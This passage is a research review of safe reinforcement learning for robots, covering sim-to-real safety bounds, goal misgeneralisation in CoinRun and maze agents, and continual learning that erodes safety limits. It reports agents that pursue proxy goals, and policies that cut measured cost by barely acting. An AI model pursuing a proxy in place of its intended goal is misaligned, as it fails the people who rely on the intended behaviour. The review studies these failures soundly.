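Simulating a wider range of worlds doesn't always help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle setting that varied between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The car still broke its safety constraint when they tested it in a more realistic simulator.

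### Charging for disagreement

As and colleagues' method, SPiDR, makes the robot pay for entering states where the simulator may be wrong. It rests on an upper bound for the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the simulator's predictions of the next state are from what happens on the real robot. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. The bound includes the discount factor γ because the simulator can be wrong at every step. With γ at 0.99, L at 2 and an average mismatch of 0.01, the second term is 99 × 2 × 0.01, or 1.98. A policy with a simulated cost of 3 would have a real cost of at most 4.98, within a budget of 5, but one with a simulated cost of 4.8 could reach 6.78 and exceed the budget.

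The bound averages the mismatch over the states that the policy visits in simulation. A policy can therefore lower its bound by staying where the simulator is accurate. Unfortunately, engineers cannot calculate the mismatch without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute. At each step of training, the program takes the robot's current state and action and computes the next state in several simulators with different physical settings. It adds up the variances of their predictions to get a single number, v, and trains the policy on the cost

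c + λv

where c is the ordinary cost and λ is a weight that the engineer chooses.

Suppose nine of ten simulators predict that a car entering a bend won't slide sideways, and the tenth predicts a slide of half a metre. The variance of these predictions is 0.0225, so with λ at 45 the penalty is about 1. It applies in all ten simulators, including the nine that predict no slide. In the averaging example, adding 1 to the cost of each run would raise the average from 4.8 to 5.8. The policy would then exceed the budget, and training would have to find another one.

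### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained in this way meets its budget in reality if the penalty is never smaller than the true mismatch term. Like any CMDP constraint, the guarantee covers the expected cost rather than every run. It also requires that some policy can satisfy the stricter budget, and that a small change in the robot's state has only a proportionally small effect on its expected future cost. The last condition is hard for a legged robot to meet, because a one-centimetre difference in foot height can determine whether the foot clears a step.

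The proof that disagreement between simulators can stand in for their mismatch with the real robot needs further assumptions. The real robot must behave much like the average of the randomised simulators, no single simulator may stray far from that average, and the range of possible states must be limited. The simulators' predictions must also always differ by some minimum amount. Otherwise, simulators that all used the same wrong mass could agree closely, and the penalty would vanish despite the mismatch. Even under these assumptions, the result holds only with high probability, and it includes an error term that more simulation cannot remove.

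The theory doesn't give engineers a value for λ. As and colleagues first choose a range of values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start with the largest value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the starting value is large enough, even the first real run is safe, and later runs only improve performance. Whether it is large enough depends on how well the engineers already know how accurate their simulator is.

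### Trials on a car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The safety cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted for more. The Go1 followed changing velocity commands, with a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint entered the outermost 25 per cent of its range. The researchers trained every policy only in simulation, then ran each one five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

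SPiDR met its budget on both real robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. The pattern was the same when As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO, a different learning algorithm.

SPiDR's extra safety reduced task performance little or not at all. The car did better with SPiDR because cars trained with ordinary randomisation often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower policies did not. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. A third method, RAMU, which builds caution into its estimates of future reward and cost, followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings, and As and colleagues believe the lack of randomisation was the main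 reason for its falls.

A simpler way to allow for the gap between simulation and reality is to train with a lower safety cost budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried this on the car with budgets of 7.5 and zero. The safety cost on the real car fell, but not far enough. With a budget of zero, the learning algorithm could not find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A lower budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate.

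These trials tested errors in the simulated physics much more than errors in sensing. An external motion-capture system tracked the car, and the researchers chose a joint-angle limit for the Go1 partly because the robot measures its joint angles reliably. A robot that had to use its own camera to judge its distance from a person would face a larger gap between simulation and reality.

### More simulated tests

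In other experiments, As and colleagues trained in one simulator and tested in another, on six tasks that included a walking humanoid, a running quadruped and the race car. In five of the tasks, the test simulator changed properties that had stayed fixed in training, such as friction or the length of a walker's torso. For the race car, only the test simulator included the forces between tyre and ground.

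SPiDR met its constraints in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation and training in a single unvaried simulator failed in all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from one standard benchmark but broke the constraint on the race car. SPiDR therefore met its constraints despite some differences that were not varied in its training simulators, possibly because disagreement about one property identifies states that are fragile in general. When a cart had to balance a pole, for instance, disagreement was highest with the pole nearly upright, where any small error can tip it over.

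SPiDR's results depend on λ. In another pole-balancing test, As and colleagues tried nine values of λ, including zero, with different amounts of variation in motor strength. A value of 0.6 satisfied the constraint every time, with some loss of reward. The number of simulators mattered less. In three of the tasks, eight or more were enough to satisfy the constraint, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer than ordinary randomisation.

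Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, tested SPiDR on three more simulated tasks, including HalfCheetah with its speed limit. Across 20 training runs per task, SPiDR stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu, their proposed rival method. They also had to tune SPiDR's penalty separately for each task. The rewards are not directly comparable, because Dejavu could use data from the simulator that stood in for reality and SPiDR used none. The results still independently support SPiDR's safety and the view that its caution can reduce reward.

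### More collisions, same safety rating

How safe a robot appears in real trials can depend on what researchers count. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a policy to drive between cylindrical obstacles. The training penalised the policy whenever it came within half a metre of an obstacle, and limited the average penalty across the worst 10 per cent of runs. They trained it on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, then ran it for 500 trials on a real Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory with the same layout.

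Besides recording collisions, He and colleagues rated the safety of each state along each run. They worked out the range of actions the policy might take if its readings were slightly wrong, then tried nine actions from that range in a simple model of the robot's motion. They rated the state safe if none of the nine led to a collision before the next decision.

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
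|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States rated safe, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| States rated safe, runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The collision rate was almost five times as high on the real robot as in simulation, but the overall safety rating hardly changed. He et al. take the steady rating as evidence that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world. The collisions are stronger evidence that it keeps them less reliably than in simulation. A 200-step run that ends in a crash would still have 97.5 per cent of its states rated safe if only the last five were dangerous. The simulated collision rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, so the true increase could be smaller or larger than measured.

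Similarly, a policy with a lower average cost can collide more often. In simulation, one rival method had an average cost of 1.17, compared with 1.52 for He and colleagues' policy, but it collided in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 1.7 per cent. He and colleagues don't report the average cost on the Jackal, so it is unclear whether their policy also exceeded a cost limit there.

He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate partly to sensor noise and motor delays. The change of robot may also have contributed. SAFTER's success rate also fell on a real Go2, even with its filter on, but the real layouts differed from its training maps. As in the clearance example, a policy can keep its learned behaviour on a real robot and still cause more accidents than in simulation.

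### Before the policy takes over

One way to limit the harm is to introduce a new policy gradually. Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, trained one policy for the task and another mainly to keep the robot from falling. They assumed the protective policy would cope better with new conditions, because a stable pose such as standing upright is usually less sensitive to changes in physics than running. In a new environment, their program starts with the protective policy alone. It then lets the task policy act whenever a learned estimate of safety is above a threshold, and lowers the threshold step by step. It allows at most two unsafe trials.

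Yu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated legged robots, all trained with domain randomisation. Randomisation alone was not enough for transfer, but the combined policies completed their tasks with few failures. The assumption that caution transfers better than skill is plausible for balance, but they acknowledge that it may not hold for other problems. For example, a robot that slows down to avoid people needs its brakes and sensors to be cautious as much as to do its task.

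Tangri and Calliess want evidence about each policy before it acts. They object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to a training procedure, not to the particular policy it produces or the place where the robot will work. Dejavu therefore needs an existing policy that is already safe in the real environment. The robot runs this policy and records its actions and safety costs, and Dejavu uses the recordings to estimate the new policy's safety costs.

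The program estimates the new policy's expected cost by reweighting the costs recorded under the old policy. If the old policy takes a recorded action with probability 0.4 and the new one would take it with probability 0.6, the program multiplies the cost at that step by 1.5. After two such steps in a row, the weight is 2.25. With enough recordings, the average of the weighted costs approaches the new policy's expected cost, as long as the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take. The program calculates an upper confidence limit for this average, adds an allowance for costs beyond the end of each recording, and releases the new policy only if the total is within the budget.

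The simulator's errors don't affect this guarantee, because the test uses only real recordings. A policy from a poor simulator is more likely to fail the test or to need more data to pass it. Tangri and Calliess divide the allowed error among all future tests. In their experiments, the chance that any policy ever released would break the limit was at most 10 per cent.

Dejavu has so far been tested only with simulators standing in for reality, and it needs a lot of data. On two of the three tasks, it was allowed 10 million recorded steps, which would take a robot acting 50 times a second about 56 hours to collect. The new policy must also behave much like the old one, or the weights become too variable to be useful. The test also assumes that the real environment stays the same, but a robot's joints wear and the ground under it changes.

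## Has the robot learned the rule, or something that went with it in training?

A robot can break a safety norm even when the physics and sensor noise match its training exactly. For example, a policy that has learned to avoid grey cylinders rather than solid objects will not avoid a red box. Most experiments on this problem used simulated game characters, whose goals were unrelated to safety.

### The coin at the end of the level

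CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

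Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent earns low reward in new conditions because it still acts capably while appearing to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a hole shows a failure of capability instead. To separate the two formally, they ask whether a path more likely came from an agent pursuing some goal or from a "device" following fixed reactions. In a small grid world, they constructed a path that led reliably to the goal's old location, and calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

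Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since an agent that has merely memorised a sequence of moves will fail from lack of skill. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the goal in training but not later. Even then, the agent may learn the intended goal. They expect it to learn the proxy if the proxy is simpler for the network to learn or offers more frequent feedback.

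The 100,000 training levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin, so the agent learned to run and jump but did not need to look for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the failure.

It is hard to tell from outside which proxy an agent has learned. In CoinRun, the critic, which predicts returns, gave the highest value to standing beside the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the character continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. An engineer who inspected only the critic would have misjudged how the agent would behave.

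Engineers also cannot assume they know which feature of an object a policy will rely on. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, tested each on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape generally guided the choice more than colour. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, however. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach first more often in about 90 per cent of pairs.

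### From missed coins to safety costs

How much of this applies to a robot's safety norms? The role of the proxy carries over directly, because a cost, like a reward, cannot tell a hazard from a cue that always appears with it. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the ideal for a robot as

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

Here a is the robot's action, u is the feature that matters, such as whether an object is solid, and v is the cue, such as the object's colour. For a given u, changing v should not change what the robot does.

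The distinction between skill and goal applies less neatly to safety. In CoinRun, avoiding monsters counts as a skill that serves the goal. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the standard agent still avoided monsters and holes while it missed the coin. This is only mildly reassuring about safety, because the test moved the coin but left the monsters unchanged. Testing whether the agent avoided danger or a particular picture of a monster would have required changing the monsters.

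There is also reason to expect this problem to be worse with costs than with rewards. An agent that seeks coins keeps finding them, but an agent that has learned to avoid collisions stops having them, so it loses the experience that could correct a wrong idea of what causes them. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a general form of this problem, which it calls policy confounding. As an agent's policy settles, the agent keeps following the same few paths, and this behaviour creates correlations in its experience that the environment alone would not produce.

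In an example from Suau and colleagues, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. When Suau and colleagues added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, its performance dropped because its location no longer reliably showed which goal was right. A robot that always keeps pillars on its right might similarly learn to respond only to pillars on that side, and do the wrong thing if a push puts one on its left.

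Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, reports that scoring each action by its advantage is a partial remedy. The advantage is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and using it gives less weight to the actions the policy already favours. Many algorithms do this, and PPO normally does too, but the agents on the ice had trained with PPO, so the remedy is evidently incomplete.

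The 2022 definition needs adjusting for safety because it identifies failure by low reward, and a robot that drives through red boxes may finish its task sooner and earn more. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition never formally says what counts as low. A cost budget would solve both problems, since a policy that exceeds it in new conditions has clearly failed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the agent must be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting, so a robot that hits a glass door because its lidar cannot detect glass does not count as having learned the wrong norm.

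Shah and colleagues also report the case closest to a safety goal. In a simulated grid, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was sensible throughout. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they did not make this mistake.

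This agent was too cautious, which wasted time but did no harm. A learned rule can also be too narrow, and then the robot hits things. To detect both errors, a test needs a solid obstacle that lacks the training cue and a harmless object that has it. A robot that avoids solid objects would go round a red box and through a grey column of steam, while one that avoids grey cylinders would hit the box and go round the steam. Making the surroundings less familiar is not enough. SAFTER did much worse on the map with a square obstacle, but that map also had tighter gaps, so the result doesn't show whether the shape mattered.

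The argument shows that a robot could learn a cue in place of a hazard and that ordinary training might not correct this, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. The risk probably varies with the norm. The policy receives a joint's torque almost directly, whereas a camera image of a person contains many features that could serve as a proxy.

### What a good average can hide

Adding a few informative levels fixed the problem in CoinRun, but a designer who doesn't know the proxy cannot deliberately add levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask whether a different training objective could find such levels automatically. They use a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A level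 is distinguishing if following the proxy in it can lose reward.

Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner does perfectly on the other 99 per cent, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this one. If 90 per cent of levels in use are distinguishing and the mouse loses 0.8 in each, its average return is 0.72 below the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to find it.

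A policy trained with a safety budget can also hit every red box and stay within the budget if red boxes are rare in training, just as the policy that failed on slippery floors still met its average budget.

The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret:

regret in a level = best return possible in that level − return the policy gets there

Minimax regret training aims to minimise a policy's largest regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible on a level. In effect, an adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary keeps picking levels with the cheese outside the corner, even if those levels were rare at first.

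The proof is short if the policy can see the whole level, because some policy then acts optimally in every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it might meet later. This rules out the corner-seeking mouse, whose regret is higher than 0.01 in some levels.

Regret has to be measured by subtracting the mouse's return from the best possible return, because an adversary that looked only for low scores would choose mazes with no route to the cheese. Every mouse scores zero in such a maze and learns nothing from it. Regret there is also zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret would not choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case return can produce policies that misgeneralise when some levels offer little reward to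 any policy.

The guarantee's conditions are demanding for a robot, because the simulator must be able to produce the distinguishing situation and must score it correctly. If the simulator contains no red boxes, or assigns no cost to hitting them, the adversary can't expose the failure. The theorems also concern a single reward, so they cover a safety cost only if the designer subtracts it from the reward rather than keeping it under a separate budget.

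Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first two, the cheese was usually in the corner or on a dish, so the proxy was to go to the corner or the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in most training levels, so collecting every key was a good proxy. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguished the proxy from the true goal, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and then tested the agents only on levels of that kind.

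Ordinary domain randomisation misgeneralised in the corner and key worlds until about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent figure from CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule of thumb. In the corner world, every regret-based method generalised correctly at 1 per cent, and some did at lower shares.

These methods still fell short of the theory. Each keeps a store of high-regret levels. The simpler one, PLR, can only replay levels it has already drawn by chance, while the more advanced one, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. The weakest point was the estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return in a level, and that is seldom known during training. ACCEL generalised well in all three worlds when the researchers supplied the true figure, even with very few distinguishing levels, but it did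 worse than domain randomisation in the key world when it used the best return the agent had achieved so far. The agent rarely did well by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible return there was too low.

When the initial training set contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identify a further limit in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once a policy has reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible, so learning can stagnate even though the policy could still improve on other levels.

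### Fewer crashes without foresight

We might expect a robot that responds to the hazard itself to notice danger before it arrives. In many driving simulators, however, the cost is zero until a collision. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026), Tetteh and Fleming tried to provide an earlier signal with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. During training, CLIP compared pictures of the scene with descriptions of safe driving and of an imminent crash. The policy received a bonus when the pictures matched the safe descriptions well. The average match with the dangerous descriptions fed into the Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty on cost.

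Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the budget. They compared their method with the same constrained algorithm without CLIP, in three settings of the MetaDrive driving simulator and in a simpler task where a car had to reach a goal.

| Simulated task | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, light traffic and small map | 14.0% | 32.7% |
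| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, dense traffic and large map | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Car reaching a goal | 13.2% | 12.7% |

Catastrophes clearly decreased only in the densest traffic, and the size of that improvement is uncertain. The improvement was 12.2 percentage points, but two sets of CLIP training runs with the same settings differed by 8.2 points.

To test whether CLIP gave advance warning, they used a third simulator, in which a race car follows a walled track. They paired frames from 1 to 40 steps before a contact with frames from other times. A useful danger score would be higher for the pre-contact frame in more than half of the pairs. Across 96 versions of the comparison, covering four scores and two policies, the pre-contact frame scored higher in 15 to just under 50 per cent of pairs. One of the scores did respond to contact already in progress, so CLIP could partly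 detect a crash but did not predict it. The multiplier hardly changed either. Averaging the scores over a whole episode removes their timing, so even a perfect warning would have lost most of its value when used this way.

"Without anticipation" therefore describes the training signal. The driving policy never saw the pictures, and Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether the policy itself reacted early. It could have learned to, because a collision in training can discourage the steering that led to it several steps earlier. A fall in crashes is poor evidence of foresight. In dense traffic, 28.6 per cent of episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2 per cent without it, so some of the cars may have stayed safe by hardly driving. On the race track, no policy completed even one of the seven stages, and costs were lower largely because the cars travelled less far.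 Evidence of foresight would have to come from the policy's actions, such as braking well before an obstacle and keeping speed when the road is clear.

### Rules given in words

One response to these problems is to give the agent the rule separately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) argue that ordinary safe-learning methods do not represent constraints explicitly, apart from the policy that maximises reward. A CMDP keeps reward and cost separate during training, but the resulting network mixes the two. An engineer cannot extract the constraint and reuse it, so each new task requires training from scratch.

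Their system consists of an interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter reads a sentence such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass", marks the forbidden cells on a map of the agent's surroundings, and predicts how many breaches the sentence allows. The policy network then receives the marked map along with its usual observations. The interpreter learned from data collected by a random policy, which steps into lava as readily as anywhere else, so its training data did not have the narrowing that Suau and colleagues describe.

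In the HazardWorld test, an agent collects objects on a grid containing lava, water and grass while following written constraints. The researchers gathered 984 constraints and kept a fifth for evaluation. In training, a ball, a box and a key were worth 1, 2 and 3 points. In evaluation, the key was worth −3, so the agent had to learn a new task while obeying constraints it had not seen. The environment did not penalise it for breaking them, and the interpreter stayed unchanged.

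The two-part agent broke fewer constraints and earned more reward than the alternatives in every grid comparison. The most informative comparison was with an agent that used the same constrained learning algorithm but processed the sentence and the observations in a single network. That agent broke more constraints on the new task and in most cases failed to learn the new rewards, which suggests that it could not transfer what it had learned about the constraints. The two-part agent also handled several constraints at once, although it had trained on one at a time, because the researchers could add the marked maps together. In a second set of tests, with a simulated robot, it did better than the alternatives in most cases, but its overall performance still left much room for improvement.

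Separating the rule from the task makes the rule easier to inspect and reuse, but does not ensure that the interpreter has learned the right thing. Only the wording, layout and rewards changed between training and evaluation, while lava, water and grass stayed the same. An interpreter that recognises lava by its colour would pass this test and might still miss lava of another colour.

### The missing test on a physical robot

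A search found no study that separated a hazard from its cue for a physical robot trained by reinforcement learning, although one may exist. The nearest experiments used robots that had learned from demonstrations. For example, *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a 2026 paper on a vision-language-action model, used a cup's colour and a towel in the background as misleading cues and involved no hazard.

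*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) comes closer, because the mistake did some damage. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull occurred more often against a white background. In tests against white, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the upper book fell. It succeeded in 44 per cent of trials. The researchers then identified the demonstrations responsible for the error and rebalanced the training data, which raised success to 84 per cent.

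## Does safe behaviour survive further learning?

Rebalancing the data and retraining fixed most of the robot's mistakes with the books. Engineers would like robots to keep improving this way after delivery, as their joints wear and their jobs change. But the same kind of update can undo earlier learning, including a safety limit. Robots can also adjust to new conditions without retraining, and the risk of losing a safety limit depends on what changes inside the controller.

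### Adjusting with and without retraining

In adaptive control, a program adjusts the controller's parameters while the robot runs, to compensate for changes in its body or surroundings. Coursey and colleagues describe it as the traditional method for systems whose behaviour changes over time, such as drones. If a robot picks up a heavy crate, for example, an adaptive controller compares the motion it predicted with the motion it measured, raises its estimate of the robot's mass, and applies more force.

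Adaptive control does not erase a speed or distance limit that an engineer has written separately from the adjustable parameters. The robot may still break the limit while its parameter estimates are wrong, for example by braking too late in the first second after it picks up a crate. Classical adaptive control also needs a model of the robot with a known structure. Newer versions work from data alone, but they typically store nothing about earlier conditions, so they must relearn the effect of the crate each time the robot picks it up.

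A policy with fixed weights can also adjust its behaviour if its input includes recent history. After a few slipping steps, it might shorten its stride because similar slips came before falls in training. This adjustment doesn't overwrite a learned limit, because the weights stay the same. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, separates such adjustments within a run from changes the robot keeps. A fixed policy can still break its limit if it estimates the conditions wrongly or if training contained nothing like them, but clearing its memory returns it to the state in which engineers tested it.

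Continued training changes a robot's weights and can teach it something its original training left out, such as how to crawl after losing a leg. While it learns, the robot has to try new actions, and some of them may break a safety limit it learned earlier. The weight updates may also remove that limit from the network.

### How training overwrites a limit

In a policy network, the weights that keep a running robot below a speed limit usually also help set its stride and balance. A learning algorithm changes each weight in the direction that improves results on recently collected data. If all that data comes from a new task, changes that ruin behaviour on the old one go unpenalised, which is how catastrophic forgetting happens.

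Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to prevent forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most before. Training minimises a number called the loss, and EWC adds a term to it:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, and Fᵢ measures its importance to that task. The strength λ is a setting that the engineer chooses. To estimate Fᵢ, the program runs the old policy and measures how sensitive its choices are to a small change in the weight:

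Fᵢ ≈ average of (∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θᵢ)²

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s.

For example, suppose λ is 10 and two weights each move by 0.1. If the first has an importance of 2, its penalty is 5 × 2 × 0.01, or 0.1. If the second has an importance of 0.02, its penalty is 0.001. The network therefore tends to learn the new task by changing weights that mattered little to the old one.

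A large enough gain on the new task can outweigh the penalty. EWC also protects whatever the old policy did, safe or unsafe, so if a runner habitually broke the speed limit, EWC helps preserve its speeding.

### Runners that lose their legs

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, tested EWC on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. During eight million steps of training, they removed or restored legs every million steps, and the learning program had access to the timing of each change. The cheetah lost its front or back leg, while the ant lost both front or both back legs. Each robot's speed limit stayed the same.

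Continued learning was necessary only when the damage was drastic. When the researchers changed only properties such as mass or friction, a single policy could learn to handle every version. A fixed policy may be enough for changes of that size, and fixing the weights removes the risk of forgetting.

The study compared three algorithms. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) makes small updates that it predicts will raise the reward while keeping the expected cost within budget. PPO with EWC tries to remember earlier tasks but ignores the cost. Safe EWC is PPO with EWC trained on a changed reward:

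r − 5c

where r is the ordinary reward and c is the cost. A cheetah running at 4.7 metres per second normally earns about 4.7 per step, but under Safe EWC it earns about −0.3. It would have to exceed 8.2 metres per second before speeding paid better than running at the limit of 3.2.

The total costs for the cheetah, averaged over its visits to each condition, were:

| Algorithm | Intact | Back leg missing | Front leg missing |
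|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 787 | 386 | 630 |
| PPO with EWC | 25,044 | 1,074 | 707 |
| Safe EWC | 680 | 396 | 17 |

PPO with EWC made the intact cheetah run as fast as it could. It broke the speed limit much less often after damage, probably because the cheetah could rarely run fast enough to break it. With the back leg missing, Safe EWC broke the limit about as often as CPO. Safe EWC was slower to learn the limit on the intact body, but by the cheetah's fourth period with that body, it was breaking the limit less often than CPO.

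When the cheetah got its missing leg back, its reward under CPO was on average 47 per cent below its level at the end of its previous period with that leg, compared with drops of 26 per cent for PPO with EWC and 20 per cent for Safe EWC. Because these figures measure lost reward, they show that the CPO policy forgot how to run well, but not that it forgot the speed limit.

On the ant, Safe EWC's costs were between 218 and 323, compared with 872 to 914 for CPO. Some of this advantage came from slow learning, because for the first four or five million steps the ant trained with Safe EWC moved too slowly to break the speed limit often. Its costs stayed below CPO's after it had learned to move well, which is stronger evidence for the method.

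### An arm and a coffee mug

In 2026, Coursey and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight algorithms and added a harder test. A simulated robot arm trained for two million steps on each of three tasks (turning off a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer), then repeated the sequence. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 for a mug lying on its side. The arm's observations included the mug's position, and episodes continued after a spill.

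Two of the added algorithms, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, use a Lagrange multiplier. CPPO-PID also responds to how quickly the cost is rising and how long it has been too high. The researchers ran each algorithm five times.

| Algorithm | Cheetah cost | Ant cost | Mug cost | Arm's task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
| CPO | 496 | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 1,010 | 55,758 | 12% |
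| CPPO-PID | 577 | 801 | 18,057 | 1% |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |
| CF-EWC | 6,294 | 11,208 | 126,259 | 79% |

The eighth algorithm, experience replay, mixed stored data from earlier tasks into each update. Its cost on the cheetah was low, at 667, largely because the cheetah hardly learned to run. It ran out of memory on the other two tests, whose states contain more numbers.

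On the ant, Safe EWC clearly had the lowest cost. The cheetah result is less certain, because the standard deviation of Safe EWC's cost was larger than the average cost. The mug costs also varied greatly across tasks and training runs.

The most direct evidence that a robot can lose a safety limit comes from when the arm changed tasks. When the arm trained with CPO first moved from the tap to the button, it incurred much higher penalties for tipping the mug. This might not be forgetting, since the arm may never have learned to keep the mug upright during the new movements. But the penalties rose sharply again when it returned to the button later in the sequence, even though it had already practised that task for two million steps. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes. The second rise supports this, although a training run that removed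 the mug penalty from the intervening tasks, or kept the arm on one task throughout, would help to separate forgetting from ordinary variation.

Safe EWC avoided these rises, but it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with CPO's 85 per cent. An arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over a mug on the way. CPPO-PID was the most extreme case, with the lowest mug cost and almost no completed tasks.

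The size of Safe EWC's penalty may explain some of its failures. The penalty subtracts 5 from a speeding runner's reward at each step, but a mug on its side has a cost of 90, so the same formula subtracts 450. The arm could easily learn to put avoiding the mug ahead of finishing the job. However, PPO-Lag adjusts its penalty automatically and still succeeded only 12 per cent of the time, so a better-chosen penalty might not be enough.

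### Did protecting the weights keep the robot safe?

Safe EWC combines a penalty on cost with protection for old weights, and the experiments don't separate their effects. When Coursey and colleagues tested EWC without the cost penalty, the cheetah's cost fell only from 7,368 to 6,423, and costs on the ant and the mug rose. Adding the penalty brought the cheetah's cost down to 393, so the penalty accounts for most of the reduction. They did not test the penalty without EWC, which leaves it unknown whether EWC helped keep costs low through further learning.

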